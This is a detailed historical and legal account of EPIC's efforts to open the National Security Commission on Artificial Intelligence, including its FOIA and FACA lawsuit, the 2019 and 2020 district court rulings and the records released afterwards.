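# EPIC's submissions to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its lawsuit to open the commission

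## The commission, EPIC and the first requests, 2018 to September 2019

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and the president on AI and national security from 2018 to October 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Almost from the start, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington, pressed the commission to let the public follow and comment on its work and to recommend binding rules for AI. When the commission kept meeting in private, EPIC sued in September 2019 and won two rulings that opened first the commission's records and then its meetings.

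### How Congress set up the commission

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, the annual US defense policy law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics named Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Congress made the commission an "independent establishment" in the executive branch and asked it to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defense needs.

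EPIC's *Index of Exhibits*, a set of letters, requests and press releases filed with its lawsuit, reproduces the nine subjects that Congress listed for the commission to review. Most concern keeping a technological lead: competitiveness, foreign investment, research funding, recruitment of talent, shared training data. Two concern possible harm. One covers the risks of military AI, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation, and the other covers "associated ethical considerations" in future defense uses. The list does not include the word "privacy", so the ethics item was the most obvious opening for a group like EPIC.

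The commission could spend up to $10 million of Defense Department money. Congress wanted an initial report within 180 days, by 9 February 2019, and fuller reports by 13 August 2019 and 13 August 2020. All the reports had to be public but could include a classified annex. The commission was due to end on 1 October 2020, but Congress later extended it by a year. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reported its dissolution date as 1 October 2021.

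According to Inside Defense, the Defense Department chose two members of the commission and the Commerce Department chose one. The other twelve were chosen by the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the six House and Senate committees responsible for armed services, intelligence and commerce.

Five of the fifteen members came from large technology companies. Schmidt had run Google from 2001 to 2011 and was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services and Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle. FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mac Thornberry, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, chose Schmidt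 and that Adam Smith, its ranking Democrat, chose Horvitz. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Most of the others had backgrounds in defense, intelligence or scientific research. They included the head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies, and a former director of the intelligence community's research agency.

EPIC objected to this balance. In a notice of 22 February 2019, EPIC (2019) drew attention to the executives from the four companies and the former Defense Department officials, and by September EPIC (2019) was calling the commission "dominated by representatives of large tech firms". That overstates the companies' share of the seats, which was a third, but the objection is stronger if one considers who chaired the commission and who was missing from it. No member came from a privacy or civil liberties organisation;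 the closest was probably Mignon Clyburn, a former federal communications regulator who was then a fellow at the Open Society Foundation. Companies that sell cloud computing and AI to the government also have an obvious interest in what an official body recommends about buying and restricting such systems.

EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), which opened the lawsuit, criticised Schmidt in particular. EPIC wrote that his statements and business practices "call into question his commitment to privacy and human rights", citing press reports of his remarks against online anonymity and in favour of a censored Google search service for China. EPIC also noted that the commission had put its first report online through Google Drive.

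### EPIC and the two openness laws

EPIC, founded in 1994, works on privacy and civil liberties, largely through research, submissions to government and lawsuits over public records. Its work on AI began with automated decisions about people. In 2015 it led a campaign for "algorithmic transparency", and by 2019 it had sued for records about a border agency's analytical system, a Homeland Security screening programme and algorithms in criminal justice. In July 2018 EPIC, about 100 experts and scientific societies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) petitioned the White House to let the public comment on national AI policy. The National Science Foundation announced a call for comments that September. EPIC considered this a success for the petition, which may explain why its first step with the commission was also to ask for public input.

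Section 1051 required the commission to publish its reports. For the meetings and papers behind those reports, EPIC relied on two general laws.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records that already exist. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified material. It normally has 20 working days to decide, and a requester who shows a "compelling need" can ask for faster processing.

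The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, requires disclosure even if nobody files a request. It covers groups that Congress, the president or an agency sets up to advise the executive branch. Such a committee must announce its meetings beforehand in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, admit the public, keep minutes and make its papers available. It can close a session to hear classified information, but ordinarily it must still give notice of the session. Under a federal regulation that EPIC cited in both its requests, a committee may not make people use FOIA to get papers that it already has to make public.

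FACA was much more useful than FOIA to a group that wanted to influence the commission's advice while it was still being formed. A FOIA request produces documents about meetings that are already over, sometimes long afterwards. FACA's requirements for advance notice and open meetings would let EPIC hear the discussion and respond before the members settled on their recommendations.

### Two sets of AI principles

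EPIC's first aim was to have the commission recommend the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of twelve principles whose drafting EPIC had led. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition that EPIC had founded, published the guidelines on 23 October 2018.

One guideline gives people the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors and logic behind it, and another gives them the right to have a human make the final determination.

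Eight are obligations, which fall on the institutions that use AI:

- identification: the public must be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system;
- fairness: the system must not reflect unfair bias or make unlawfully discriminatory decisions;
- assessment and accountability: deployment comes only after an evaluation of purpose, benefits and risks, and the institution answers for the results;
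- accuracy, reliability and validity of decisions;
- data quality, including a record of where the data came from;
- public safety, where a system controls physical devices;
- cybersecurity;
- termination: the institution must shut a system down if human control of it is no longer possible.

The last two prohibit institutions from maintaining secret profiling systems and national governments from giving their citizens or residents a general-purpose score.

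By February 2019, more than 250 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries had endorsed the guidelines, the AAAS among them. When EPIC sued later that year, it relied on much of the list, naming transparency, identification, testing, fairness, data quality, public safety, reliability and termination among the responsibilities in existing AI frameworks.

The second set came from governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, convened an expert group, took comments from civil society and adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Forty-two countries, including the United States, endorsed them, as did the G20 group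 of large economies.

Neither the Universal Guidelines nor the OECD principles are legally binding. The guidelines' authority depends on their endorsers, while the OECD principles are a recommendation that governments have made a political commitment to follow. Both cover transparency, fairness, safety and accountability, but the OECD text is more general and prohibits nothing. The two were useful to EPIC together because the guidelines contained the specific limits it wanted and the US government had signed the OECD principles. In a January 2020 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, EPIC (2020) recommended both, and it used both again in its comments to the commission later that year.

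### The letters of December 2018 and February 2019

EPIC first tried to influence the commission's membership. On 19 December 2018 it wrote to the chairs of the congressional committees that had seats to fill, urging them to nominate "computer scientists and public interest representatives who have endorsed the Universal Guidelines". This would have narrowed the field to people who had already endorsed EPIC's own document.

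EPIC also wrote after the mid-November deadline for appointments. By then, Thornberry and Smith had picked Schmidt and Horvitz, and Inside Defense reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had received notice in November of the Defense and Commerce departments' three choices. At least a third of the seats had therefore been filled before EPIC wrote. The full roster became public on 18 January 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*.

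EPIC next wrote to the commissioners on 7 February 2019, in a letter signed by its president, Marc Rotenberg, and its policy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald. The letter made two requests. The first was for public input, including public hearings like those held by an earlier federal body, the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking. As part of this request, EPIC asked the commission to issue no reports "until there has been a meaningful opportunity for public participation", and cited Japan, Canada, Germany and the European Commission as examples of governments that had consulted the public on AI.

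Second, EPIC asked the commission to recommend adopting the Universal Guidelines "across the US federal government". It described them as reflecting the insights of many experts, gave the endorsement figures and called the framework well suited to legislation. EPIC did not mention in the body of the letter that it had led the drafting, though it said so in the complaint seven months later. It also could not appeal to any US government commitment, because the OECD principles were still more than three months away.

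The letter's request that the commission hold hearings before issuing any reports conflicted with the statutory timetable. Congress had set 9 February, two days after the date of the letter, as the deadline for the initial report, and the commissioners had not yet met. The commission missed that deadline by more than five months and held no hearings in that time. According to EPIC, it never gave the letter a substantive answer.

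### Two requests for records and meetings

On 22 February 2019 EPIC, which had previously only asked, sent a request that invoked its legal rights. It addressed the request to the Defense Department, which funded the commission, and reminded the department of its duty to redirect any part that belonged elsewhere. The commission had no public website yet, so EPIC may not have known where else to write.

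Under FOIA, EPIC asked for all records "concerning the creation" of the commission, all records "arising from or related to" it, and the overdue initial report. Under FACA, it asked for the commission's papers, the same report, and "access to, and advance Federal Register notice of, all meetings", including those of working groups. EPIC also requested expedited processing, arguing that the commission's advice would shape AI policy in both Congress and the executive branch. Its main evidence of urgency was that the report was late, although two weeks earlier it had wanted no report before public consultation.

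The department replied on 28 February. It put the request in its queue for complex cases, mentioned a backlog of about 2,940 open requests, and refused to expedite because EPIC had "not clearly demonstrated how the information will lose its value" over time. It treated the letter only as a FOIA request and did not address access to meetings. EPIC appealed against the refusal on 30 April. It argued that there was an ongoing debate about military and security uses of AI, and that people could not take part in it if the records arrived after decisions had been made. By late September the department had decided neither the appeal nor the request.

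The commission met in full session on 11 March in Arlington, Virginia, and on 20 May and 11 July in Cupertino, California. It told the public about each meeting only afterwards, in a short press release. Members formed four working groups, on research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. They also began three special projects, including one on "the responsible and ethical use of AI for national security".

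The commission had some grounds for privacy, since its May and July sessions included classified briefings that it could have closed to the public even under FACA. Those briefings would not explain why it gave no advance notice, or why it published no agendas or minutes for the unclassified parts.

The commission approached outsiders once that summer, in July, when Schmidt and Work published an article in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, inviting papers on five questions the commission had chosen. EPIC objected that contributors had to follow the magazine's submission rules and that there was no way to comment on anything else. On 31 July the commission sent Congress its initial report, four pages on its activities and plans. In it the commission promised to bring ethics into all of its work and said that its ethics project was cooperating closely with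 the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that was drafting its own AI principles. Schmidt had chaired that board since 2016. The commission then missed the 13 August deadline for its first full report.

EPIC sent a second, simpler request on 11 September 2019, this time directly to the commission. It asked under both FOIA and FACA for all records and other documents "made available to or prepared for or by" the commission or any of its parts. It also asked under FACA for "contemporaneous access" to all meetings, with notice in the Federal Register, naming the full sessions it expected in September and November. EPIC now also argued that the commission was itself an agency under FOIA, which soon became a central issue in the lawsuit.

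The commission's staff replied the next morning that they had forwarded the request for review and would like to host EPIC "for a meeting to discuss our work". The reply was friendlier than anything EPIC had received from the Defense Department, but a private meeting would not provide the public access EPIC had asked for.

A week later, on 18 and 19 September, the commission met again in Arlington without notice. EPIC worked this out from a State Department official's public schedule and a tweet by a researcher who had briefed the commission. EPIC's *Secret AI Policy Meetings Continue* (2019) described it as "at least the fourth such meeting". It may not have been a full session, since EPIC later left it out of a list of the commission's plenary meetings.

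By the end of September the commission had held at least 13 closed meetings. EPIC had used that figure as early as 11 September, when the initial report supported only 12 (three plenary meetings and nine working group meetings). The September session brought the documented total to 13. The true number was probably higher, because the working groups met monthly and the commission had published no count since July. Commissioners and staff had also received more than 100 classified and unclassified briefings. EPIC found no public sign that privacy had come up in any of this work.

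The commission had offered EPIC access to only one official event, a conference on 5 November to mark the delivery of its interim report to Congress. EPIC filed suit on 27 September. By then, the ten days that FOIA allows for deciding whether to expedite a request had run out on the September request, but the 20 working days for deciding the request itself had not.

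## The lawsuit and the two rulings, September 2019 to June 2020

EPIC sued the commission, the Defense Department, Schmidt and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, in the federal district court in Washington. The case, No. 19-2906, went to Judge Trevor McFadden. Law & Crime's *Federal Judge Orders National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Open Meetings* identifies him as an appointee of President Trump.

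The complaint had eight counts, partly because EPIC made each of its FACA claims in two forms. Unlike FOIA, which lets a requester sue for records, FACA does not itself authorize lawsuits. The same court had held this in another EPIC case, against a federal committee on drones, and EPIC did not dispute it here. EPIC therefore based one form of each claim on mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty when no other adequate remedy exists. It based the other on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

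| Count | Legal basis | What EPIC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | FACA, through mandamus | No notice of meetings and no public access | EPIC won, June 2020 |
| II, III | APA | The same | Dismissed, June 2020 |
| IV | FACA, through mandamus | No public access to records | EPIC won, June 2020 |
| V | APA | The same | Dismissed, June 2020 |
| VI | FOIA | Missed deadlines | Survived, December 2019 |
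| VII | FOIA | Wrongful refusal to expedite | Survived, December 2019 |
| VIII | FOIA | Wrongful withholding of records | Went ahead after December 2019 |

EPIC filed its complaint with a request for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a court has decided the case. The injunction would have required the commission and the Defense Department to process EPIC's FOIA requests immediately. The judge denied the request on 16 October because EPIC had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that winning the case later could not undo.

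The hearing still helped EPIC. It revealed that the commission probably held the records EPIC wanted, had no FOIA requests pending from anyone else, and had no system for handling such requests. The government argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission at all. The judge ordered both sides to brief that question quickly and answered it within ten weeks of EPIC filing suit.

### The December ruling: an agency under FOIA

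FOIA applies only to an "agency", which it has defined since 1974 to include any "establishment in the executive branch". In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, McFadden (2019) relied on that phrase to decide whether the commission was an agency. Section 1051 of the defense act placed the commission "in the executive branch" and classed it as an "independent establishment" as defined in section 104 of title 5 of the US Code. Section 104 defines that term, with some exceptions, as "an establishment in the executive branch". The judge thought that Congress "could have hardly been clearer". This slightly overstates the clarity, since readers must follow a cross-reference to find the matching words, but the words do match.

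McFadden also had a close precedent in *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1990). In that case the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind the Washington district court, held that FOIA covered a safety board that Congress had called an "independent establishment in the executive branch". It did so because FOIA and the board's statute used the same terms and nothing in the board's statute exempted it. EPIC pointed to ten more bodies that Congress had described this way, including the Postal Service, the National Archives and the Armed Forces Retirement Home, and all ten had FOIA websites. McFadden gave this some weight, though he noted that a body may answer requests without being legally required to.

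Another section of the same defense act created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a temporary body on cyber policy. Congress did not place that commission in the executive branch, and it declared that FOIA "shall not apply" to its activities and records. Congress therefore knew how to exempt a commission from FOIA and had not done so for the AI commission.

The government did not directly answer these points about the text. It argued that the court should not read the definition literally, and relied on *Soucie v. David* (1971). In that case, the D.C. Circuit decided whether a White House science office was an agency by looking at what the office did, and treated a unit as an agency if it had "substantial independent authority". Congress widened FOIA's definition of an agency three years later. The conference report on the amendment, which explains what House and Senate negotiators intended,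 endorsed the result in *Soucie* for the Executive Office of the President and excluded units there whose "sole function is to advise and assist the President". Courts have since used the *Soucie* test to exempt some White House units that the text alone would cover.

The government drew a broader rule from these cases, arguing that a court should use the functional test instead of the text whenever applying FOIA to a body would raise a separation-of-powers problem. It said the commission raised such a problem because members of Congress appointed most of its members and the president "exerts no control" over it. In its view, the commission would be exempt under the functional test because it only gave advice.

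McFadden rejected the rule for three reasons. First, courts may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when a text is ambiguous, and he found no ambiguity here. Second, the D.C. Circuit had decided *Energy Research* on the text, even though it came after several of the White House cases. Third, the White House cases dealt with the specific danger that Congress might intrude on the president's daily work by exposing the papers of close advisers, and the government had itself stressed the commission's distance from the president. If the commission was an agent of Congress or an independent agency, he saw no constitutional obstacle to making it disclose records.

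The government's best precedent not involving the White House was *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997), in which the D.C. Circuit considered separation of powers. Congress appoints most of the Smithsonian's regents, much as it appointed most of the commissioners. But Congress had said that the commission was an establishment in the executive branch. It had never said whether the Smithsonian was one, so the court in *Dong* had to rely on other evidence. McFadden did not decide whether the way Congress appointed the commissioners was constitutional, which was a separate question from whether FOIA applied.

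He also wrote that the commission would qualify even under the functional test, because it investigated, evaluated and recommended, as the nuclear safety board had done. He said that the ruling did not depend on this, but the remark became important later.

The judge also refused to dismiss the counts on deadlines and expedited processing. He found that EPIC had plausibly alleged urgency, because the public would have little chance to influence the commission's recommendations if the records stayed closed until the commission had made them. He noted that neither count now had much practical value, since EPIC's request was the first the commission had received and was already at the front of the queue.

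### The June ruling: three definitions

The December ruling concerned existing records and did not open any meetings. EPIC (2019) reported that at a hearing later that month the judge ordered briefs on the commission's duties under FACA. On 31 January 2020 the government moved to dismiss all five FACA and APA counts (U.S. Department of Justice, *Motion to Dismiss*, 2020), and EPIC asked for judgment in its favour on the same counts.

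On 1 June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under FOIA, as he had already held, and an advisory committee under FACA, but not an agency under the APA.

The court addressed the APA question first because the answer determined whether it could hear three of the counts. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The APA gives that consent for suits against an "agency", which it defines as "each authority of the Government". Before 1974 FOIA used the same definition, and *Soucie* had interpreted it to require substantial independent authority. The 1974 amendment widened the definition for FOIA alone. FOIA therefore covers every APA agency and can also cover bodies that fall outside the APA.

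The judge said both sides were wrong to assume that the December ruling also made the commission an agency under the APA. His earlier remark about the functional test was not necessary to that ruling, so it did not bind him. He called it "dicta upon dicta" because he had taken it from a similar aside in *Energy Research*. The government's assumption could not settle the matter either, because parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by agreement.

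Reconsidering the question, the judge found two marks of substantial independent authority in the D.C. Circuit's cases: power to investigate, and power to make final and binding decisions. In a 1974 case, scientific panels that reviewed grant applications lacked such authority because they could influence a grant but not award one. The Smithsonian lacked it because it made no binding rules and issued no orders. The commission could only review and report. It gathered information through briefings, but nothing suggested that it could subpoena witnesses or punish them for refusing to appear.

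In December the judge had said that the commission's functions matched those of the nuclear safety board. In June he reversed that view, pointing out that the board could compel testimony, demand documents and impose reporting requirements on the energy secretary, and that the commission had no comparable powers. The June view is more convincing, because a power to recommend gives a body little power to govern.

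EPIC lost its three APA counts as a result. It had alleged in its complaint that the commission was an APA agency, but had called it "purely advisory in nature" in its brief on the FOIA question. The finding still helped EPIC with the FACA counts, because a body that can only advise fits naturally into a law about advisory committees.

FACA's definition has four parts:

- the body is a committee, commission or similar group, or a subgroup of one;
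- a statute, the president or an agency established it, or the president or an agency uses it;
- its purpose is to provide advice or recommendations to the president or to federal agencies or officers;
- its members are not all "full-time, or permanent part-time" federal officers or employees.

Congress had created a commission by statute to make recommendations to the president, among others, so the judge easily found the first three parts met. He again relied on the lack of an exemption for the AI commission. In the 2019 defense act, Congress exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from both FACA and FOIA, and another technology committee from parts of FACA. A year later it extended the AI commission in a law that exempted an advisory board for the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, but again did not exempt the AI commission. The government replied that Congress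 sometimes states outright that FACA applies to a body, and had not done so here. McFadden called this a fair point but a weak one, since the government's only example came from a different law.

### The government's objections to double coverage

The government's main objection was that a body could not be an agency and an advisory committee at once. *Gates v. Schlesinger* (1973) had stated that an advisory committee is not an agency, and *Wolfe v. Weinberger* (1975) had rejected a "double identity". Three later district court decisions had followed them, including the one in EPIC's drone case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had taken the same view in 1988.

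The judge's holding that the commission was not an agency under the APA removed most of the difficulty. FACA uses the APA's definition of an agency, not FOIA's wider one, and *Gates* was decided a year before the wider one existed. The 1988 opinion contrasted advisory committees with bodies that have substantial independent authority. At most, then, these authorities showed that an APA agency could not be an advisory committee. None of the later decisions had considered a body that was an agency under FOIA alone.

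The *Wolfe* court also noted that FACA excludes committees made up entirely of full-time federal employees, and took this as a sign that Congress meant to keep agencies and advisory committees separate. McFadden saw no basis for assuming that every agency consists only of such employees. The government's own argument that the commissioners worked part-time undermined that assumption.

The government also argued that a body that was both an agency and an advisory committee could use FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects certain internal memos and letters, to withhold papers that FACA generally requires committees to open. Earlier courts had worried about that loophole when a committee already under FACA might gain a new means of secrecy by becoming an agency. Here, FOIA already applied, so the exemption was available, and the government was using it as a reason to escape FACA altogether. McFadden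 also noted that FACA makes its disclosure rule "subject to" FOIA, including its exemptions, so Congress had already specified how the two laws fit together.

That answer defeated the objection, but it might also let the commission withhold some documents from EPIC. The judge did not decide which of the commission's drafts and memos Exemption 5 would protect, leaving any such dispute until the commission withheld a document on that ground.

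The government also objected that the commission would have to do duplicate work, answering requests for old records while continuing to publish new ones. McFadden found these duties "complementary, not conflicting" and compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god who looks both backward and forward. He thought the burden was far short of absurd, noting that federal prosecutors already work under at least three different sets of disclosure rules. If FOIA covered some staff papers that FACA did not, as the government contended, the commission would just have more to disclose.

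The government's last substantial objection was that the commission was exempt under the fourth part of FACA's definition because the commissioners were "permanent part-time" federal employees. The judge disagreed that they were either permanent or part-time. Congress had called the commission a "temporary organization" and appointed its members for the life of the commission, which had a fixed end date. The government cited a definition of "permanent" from a civil service pay regulation, but that definition excluded appointments that a law designates as temporary.

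McFadden also found that the members were not part-time under the civil service rules. Those rules distinguish part-time work, which an agency can schedule regularly in advance, from "intermittent" work, which is "sporadic and unpredictable". He classed the commissioners' work as intermittent because they had other jobs, met in full session every other month and met in working groups monthly. This is the weaker of his two grounds, as a meeting every month or two sounds fairly regular. But the government did not argue that the work was part-time, and the finding that the posts were temporary was enough by itself. He also repeated a warning from a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision on President Clinton's health care task force that FACA would be easy to avoid if the government could appoint private citizens as short-term employees and then claim the exemption.

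### What the court ordered

Mandamus requires a clear right to relief, a clear duty on the official and no adequate alternative. The judge had removed the alternative when he dismissed the APA counts, and he had established the right and the duty when he held that FACA applied. He rejected the government's arguments that FACA did not apply, that the APA gave EPIC an adequate alternative, and that EPIC had pleaded its mandamus claims too vaguely.

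He held that EPIC was entitled to writs of mandamus requiring the commission and its officers to announce meetings in good time, admit the public and let anyone inspect and copy the commission's records. He also held that EPIC was entitled to a declaration that the commission had these duties. According to EPIC, the court ordered the commission to publish the records "on a rolling basis".

The opinion was less definite about the four working groups, where the commission did much of its work. FACA's definition of an advisory committee mentions subgroups, and the judge, in describing the relief, cited EPIC's demand for all records, "including but not limited to" those of the working groups and special projects. But he did not separately find that the groups were advisory committees or say whether their monthly sessions had to be open to the public.

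The relief did nothing about the meetings the commission had already held in private or the conclusions it had reached in them. A stronger remedy was possible. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2021), another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a November 2020 order against a different federal commission that had also violated FACA. The order barred the government from publishing any unrestricted copy of that commission's report until it had filed a charter, announced future meetings, appointed a responsible federal officer and made the membership fairly balanced. EPIC had publicly objected to the AI commission's make-up, but its complaint included no claim about balance.

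### Later law

EPIC's chronology of the case, which runs to the settlement in July 2021, lists no appeal of either ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the district court dismissed the case that month after the parties settled. The two opinions therefore remain decisions of a single district judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

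In April 2021 the D.C. Circuit decided EPIC's appeal in the drone case, narrowing what a similar plaintiff could get from FACA alone (Katsas and Wilkins, 2021). The majority held, over a partial dissent, that section 10(b) of FACA does not require an advisory committee to release its subgroups' records if the subgroups never passed them on to it. That makes it hard to read the June 2020 ruling as opening all the AI commission's working-group papers. It also makes the December ruling more useful to EPIC, which could still request those papers under FOIA.

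FACA plaintiffs have continued to sue under both mandamus and the APA. In *American Chemistry Council, Inc. v. National Academy of Sciences* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a trade association used both to challenge a committee reviewing the hazards of formaldehyde. The exclusion for federal employees is also still in dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* describes a 2025 suit over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit, in which the government argued that the exclusion covered Elon Musk because he was a presidential adviser.

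Lawsuits over DOGE also revived the argument about what makes a body an agency under FOIA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. U.S. DOGE Serv* (2025) summarises a March 2025 ruling that DOGE probably had substantial independent authority and was therefore an agency. That June the Supreme Court narrowed the evidence the plaintiff could seek. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*, the justices said a body's status under FOIA cannot depend on its "ability to persuade". This fits McFadden's June 2020 view that influence is not authority, but is hard to reconcile with his aside in December 2019 that investigating and recommending were enough.

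The DOGE dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in March, challenged another order for evidence about DOGE's influence. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (2026), the group seeking DOGE's records, replied in June and began from the phrase that had decided EPIC's case, "establishment in the executive branch". A decision limited to the White House would leave the December ruling's reasoning intact, because McFadden relied on the commission being outside the White House.

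The FACA provisions cited in these opinions now have different section numbers. In December 2022 Congress moved the act from an appendix to title 5 of the US Code into chapter 10 of that title, without changing its substance. The rules on meetings and records that EPIC enforced, formerly section 10 of the act, are now section 1009.

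## The records, the public meetings and the settlement, 2020 to 2021

The commission sent EPIC its first records on 27 January 2020, eight weeks after the ruling that FOIA applied to the commission, and agreed the same day to expedite EPIC's request. It sent another batch near the end of every month until February 2021. In March 2020 the judge ordered the commission to process 800 pages a month, which meant reviewing them but not necessarily releasing them.

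EPIC lists fourteen releases by the commission and five by other agencies:

| Date | Released by | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Jan 2020 | Commission | Emails on two footnotes in the interim report |
| 28 Feb | Commission | Staff emails and research |
| 6 Mar | Defense Department | Emails on setting up and funding the commission |
| 31 Mar | Commission | Papers for the May 2019 plenary meeting |
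| 30 Apr | Commission | Plenary and working-group papers, status reports |
| 8 May | Defense Department | More on set-up and funding |
| 29 May | Commission | Working-group papers, briefing on advisory commissions |
| 30 June | Commission | Working-group papers, report on public-private partnerships |
| 23 July | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Presentation on AI and threats |
| 31 July | Commission | Working-group agendas and conclusions, presentation on AI in the workplace |
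| 28 Aug | Commission | Delegation letter from Schmidt, research roadmap |
| 30 Sept | Commission | Memos, working-group papers, administrative records |
| 30 Oct | Commission | Correspondence with Congress, job descriptions |
| 30 Nov | Commission | Emails of Catz, Horvitz and Jassy |
| 31 Dec | Commission | Emails of Moore and Schmidt |
| 29 Jan 2021 | Commission | Emails of Schmidt |
| 26 Feb | Commission | Emails of Schmidt and Catz, report on risk management |
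| 18 Mar | White House science office | Redacted presentation on AI policy |
| 19 Mar | National Science Foundation | Presentations on AI policy |

EPIC dates the Defense Department's first release to 28 February in its summary of the case and to 6 March in its list. The March date is more likely, because the file containing the department's index of redactions carries that date. EPIC may have confused this release with the commission's, which came on 28 February.

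EPIC puts the total at "thousands of pages", but its page numbering allows a closer estimate. EPIC stamped a running number on the commission's records, and an email from Schmidt in the last batch, released by NSCAI (2021), is numbered 2,412. The commission numbered the same page 4,051. It also numbered pages it withheld, which probably explains much of the difference.

The commission withheld a much larger share of pages in November 2020 than in March. In March it reviewed 554 pages, released 477, withheld one and referred the other 76 to the agencies they concerned. In November, according to a letter from NSCAI (2020), it released 139 pages and withheld 155 in full, although EPIC had by then narrowed its request.

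The Defense Department's records help explain why the commission started so late. A Vaughn index is the list in which an agency justifies what it withholds. The Department of Defense's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for the first release includes an email of 22 January 2019 on how to distribute the commission's funds. The department's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for the second release includes another, from a week earlier, on the "Commission Stand-Up Process". The department was therefore still working out how to pay the commission less than three weeks before its initial report was due.

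### The footnotes in the interim report

On 5 November 2019 EPIC asked the commission to give priority to three points in its new interim report: footnote 179, on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); footnote 196, on "government access to data on Americans"; and the names of everyone the staff had consulted. NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for the first release records these points.

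NSCAI (2020) released emails about footnote 179 from 18 October 2019. The commission's director of research had a draft passage reporting that allies wanted common standards for ethical AI but that "divergent views on data privacy present significant hurdles". A colleague supplied a supporting paragraph, contrasting Europe's "privacy-first approach" with the freer data flows that the United States and Japan wanted, and arguing that the GDPR had made European technology companies less competitive.

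The colleague's evidence was one working paper on venture capital, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. According to the email, the number of EU deals fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones, and their average value fell by 33.8 percent. The figures are 17.6 and 39.6 percent in the November 2018 version of the paper, which the commission released with the email, though the staff member may have used another version. A more serious weakness is that the economists' data ended in September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect. They could measure only a short-run effect on investment, which is thin support for a claim about the competitiveness of a whole industry.

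The paper, which was already public, made up 42 of the 105 pages EPIC counted in the first release. The commission blacked out the names of the staff who wrote the emails. It also withheld a 46-page staff memo on international cooperation that it had identified as relevant to the same footnote, saying the memo mixed facts with staff opinions and recommendations.

For footnote 196, the commission released an email of 17 October 2019 headed "surveillance". In it, a staff member had copied passages from two articles, one by the National Security Agency's general counsel and one by a former counsel. The former counsel's article predicted that people would come to worry as much about the state's access to data it already held as about how it collected data. The staff member suggested "a brief reference" to show that the issue fell within the commission's research. EPIC said the email cited the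 general counsel's article "favorably" and that the report itself called for greater government access to Americans' data. The staff member's covering note is more tentative, proposing a topic to study but no change in the law.

EPIC also wrote that the second release showed the commission knew of EPIC's work on bias, transparency and accountability. That is plausible but does not prove much, because EPIC had written to every commissioner in February 2019. NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for that release lists an email of 27 August 2019 forwarding readings for the ethics project, which would be a natural place for EPIC's work to appear. Even if the commission knew of the work, it may not have considered it when drafting the interim report.

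### The presentation on Chinese technology

In April 2020 EPIC announced that it had obtained an "internal report" that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The document was NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a presentation of more than 100 slides from the papers for the plenary meeting of 20 May 2019. It was probably not internal, since NSCAI (2020) told EPIC in the letter accompanying the release that the eight main records had been "developed by someone else (government, media, or a third-party expert)".

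The slides name no author, but several point to Google. They contain shortened links of a kind technology companies use internally, warn about services that "never touch Google" and recommend competing "head to head" with Chinese companies in emerging markets. Someone at Google probably wrote at least part of the presentation for colleagues. If so, that supports EPIC's complaint about technology companies' influence better than the lines EPIC quoted do.

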